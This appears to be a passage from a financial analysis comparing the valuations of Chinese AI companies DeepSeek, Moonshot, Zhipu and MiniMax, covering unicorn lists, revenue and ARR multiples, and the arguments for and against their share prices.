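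Zhipu's convertible bond has a larger effect, because bondholders would almost certainly exchange it for 26.4 million new shares if the price were that high. With those shares included, Zhipu would match DeepSeek's $91.7 billion valuation at about HK$1,395 a share. It would overtake Moonshot for second place at about HK$800, still more than double its December price.

These prices assume that DeepSeek's value stays the same. Its planned Shanghai listing would replace October's valuation with a daily one, and both companies' values would then change.

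### Published lists of private companies

Dina counts 381 Chinese unicorns, 38 more than a year earlier. The earlier total of 343 matches the 2025 count for China in the best-known list of this kind, the Global Unicorn Index from the Shanghai research company Hurun.

Hurun includes companies founded in 2000 or later that are worth at least $1 billion and do not trade on a stock exchange, whatever they sell. ByteDance therefore ranks far above every specialist AI developer on such a list, and DeepSeek cannot come first in China while ByteDance remains private.

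A list's cut-off date matters just as much, because the list may come out months later. A list with a cut-off of 1 January 2026 could have included Zhipu and MiniMax, which were still private for another week. Moonshot would have entered at $4.3 billion. DeepSeek had never sold shares to outsiders, so the compilers would have had to estimate its value or leave it out. A reader in June would have found a very different order from the one in the Wall Street Journal.

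Lists also tend to keep old valuations. 01.AI and Baichuan could still count as unicorns based on their 2023 and 2024 valuations, even if nobody would invest at those prices today.

### Value as a multiple of revenue

The table's annual revenue estimates for Zhipu and MiniMax are twice their published revenue for the first half of 2026. The estimate for DeepSeek is its reported revenue for January to July multiplied by 12/7. Moonshot has published no accounts. The last two columns use annual recurring revenue (ARR), or a similar annualised figure, where a recent one exists.

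| Company | Revenue scaled to a year | Multiple in mid-June | Multiple at latest value | ARR | Multiple of ARR at latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $121 million | about 430 | about 740 | $1 billion (September) | 90 |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | $1 billion (August) | 50 |
| Zhipu | $284 million | about 290 | about 80 | $1.6 billion (August) | 14 |
| MiniMax | $233 million | about 70 | about 50 (July value) | – | – |

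The calculation for DeepSeek's latest multiple of scaled revenue is:

$90 billion ÷ ($70.7 million × 12 ÷ 7) = about 740

DeepSeek's valuation is 740 times its revenue when sales from the first seven months are scaled up to a full year, but the same valuation is only 90 times ARR. Neither method suits a company whose sales are growing this fast, because the first misses the later surge and the second is accurate only if the surge lasts.

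Zhipu's figures have the same problem. An ARR of $1.6 billion means sales of about $133 million in August, almost as much as the company's revenue for the first half of the year. The ARR covers only sales of model access, so total revenue was probably somewhat higher.

The mid-June multiples also use revenue figures that came out only in August, so most people who bought in June were relying on estimates.

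The last column also mixes dates. Zhipu's multiple of 14 compares a December share price with August sales. The true multiple is lower if Zhipu has kept growing since August, and higher if it has lost customers to Moonshot or Alibaba. Fear of such losses may be one reason its shares fell.

Cash affects the comparison too. DeepSeek's value includes the $15.8 billion it raised in October, and without that money its multiple of ARR falls from 90 to about 75. Zhipu's July placement raised about $4 billion, equal to 18% of its December market value. Investors were therefore valuing Zhipu's business at a multiple below 14, unless it had already spent most of the money.

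### Why the most valuable company need not have the highest multiple

In mid-June Zhipu was the most valuable Chinese AI startup, but DeepSeek had the highest value relative to revenue. DeepSeek was worth a little over 60% as much as Zhipu, with only 43% as much scaled revenue.

By December, among the companies with comparable figures, DeepSeek ranked first by both value and multiple of ARR, Moonshot second and Zhipu third. The order by ARR itself was almost the reverse, with Zhipu well ahead of the other two.

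DeepSeek's low revenue is partly its own choice. Investors who think it could charge more will accept a high multiple of revenue, because they expect sales to catch up. Zhipu has already raised its prices and turned its programming service into a large business, so less of its potential revenue is still to come.

### Are investors paying for something real?

Defenders of the high prices, such as the investors who spoke to Caijing about DeepSeek, cite future models and the chance of human-level AI rather than current sales. Zhipu makes a similar case to shareholders. Jiang reported in July that the company was putting the long-term goal of human-level AI ahead of quick profits, even as technology shares fell.

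National standing may also add to DeepSeek's valuation. Gordon writes that companies regarded as "national champions" tend to list in mainland China first, because they dominate their field or replace foreign technology that US export controls restrict. DeepSeek, which Gordon calls perhaps China's most respected AI lab, is preparing to list in Shanghai. Such a company might expect government help with chips, data centres or customers.

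The mix of investors in DeepSeek's second round fits this explanation, since many may have wanted more than a financial return. TMTPost reports that 41.9% of the money came from technology companies and only 26.5% from venture capital, with most of the rest from state-owned investors.

Moonshot is a useful comparison because its ARR was also about $1 billion. Even excluding the new cash from October, investors paid about 75 times ARR for DeepSeek and 50 times for Moonshot. DeepSeek's reputation could explain the difference, and so could its choice of stock market, since Gordon notes that mainland exchanges give companies access to local retail investors. A buyer in October might have cared little about DeepSeek's national standing and expected those investors to pay more after the listing.

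Critics point to the gap between share prices and sales. Yu and Vishnoi called Zhipu and MiniMax "hot, unprofitable" stocks when both traded at hundreds of times sales. Dina questioned whether Zhipu, still losing a lot of money, could turn its June rally into a lasting business. Dina thought investors were betting partly on an opening that Washington had accidentally created when Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 model. If so, some of Zhipu's value depended on American policy, which could change again.

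Zhipu's record supports both sides. Those who expected rapid growth were right, because its August ARR was more than five times its scaled first-half revenue. But its value fell by 72% between 15 June and 4 December, from a price that already reflected the expected growth.

Comparing one AI company with another did not protect investors either. When Zhipu's value passed HK$1 trillion in June, Wallstreetcn argued in a headline that it was time to revalue MiniMax. Less than three weeks later, MiniMax was selling new shares at a third below its 12 June price. Zhipu was a poor benchmark in June because its own price was about to collapse.

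The widest gap is now between private and public prices. In December, stock-market investors valued Zhipu at 14 times its August ARR, less than the 25 times that OpenAI's investors paid. At Zhipu's multiple, DeepSeek and Moonshot would each be worth about $14 billion, and Zhipu would rank first among the three.

That calculation makes the private companies look too expensive, because their valuations are older. On 9 October, around the time of their latest rounds, Zhipu traded at about 25 times its August ARR. DeepSeek's multiple was still more than three times as high, and faster growth does not easily explain the difference. DeepSeek's revenue had roughly doubled in a few months, probably in large part because it raised its prices, while Zhipu's usage had risen more than fortyfold since January.

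DeepSeek would need an ARR of $3.6 billion to be worth $90 billion at OpenAI's multiple of 25. To be worth $50 billion at the same multiple, Moonshot would need an ARR of $2 billion, which it told investors it could reach by the end of 2026. DeepSeek's revenue therefore has much further to grow, and the chips it would need to serve enough customers are still in short supply.
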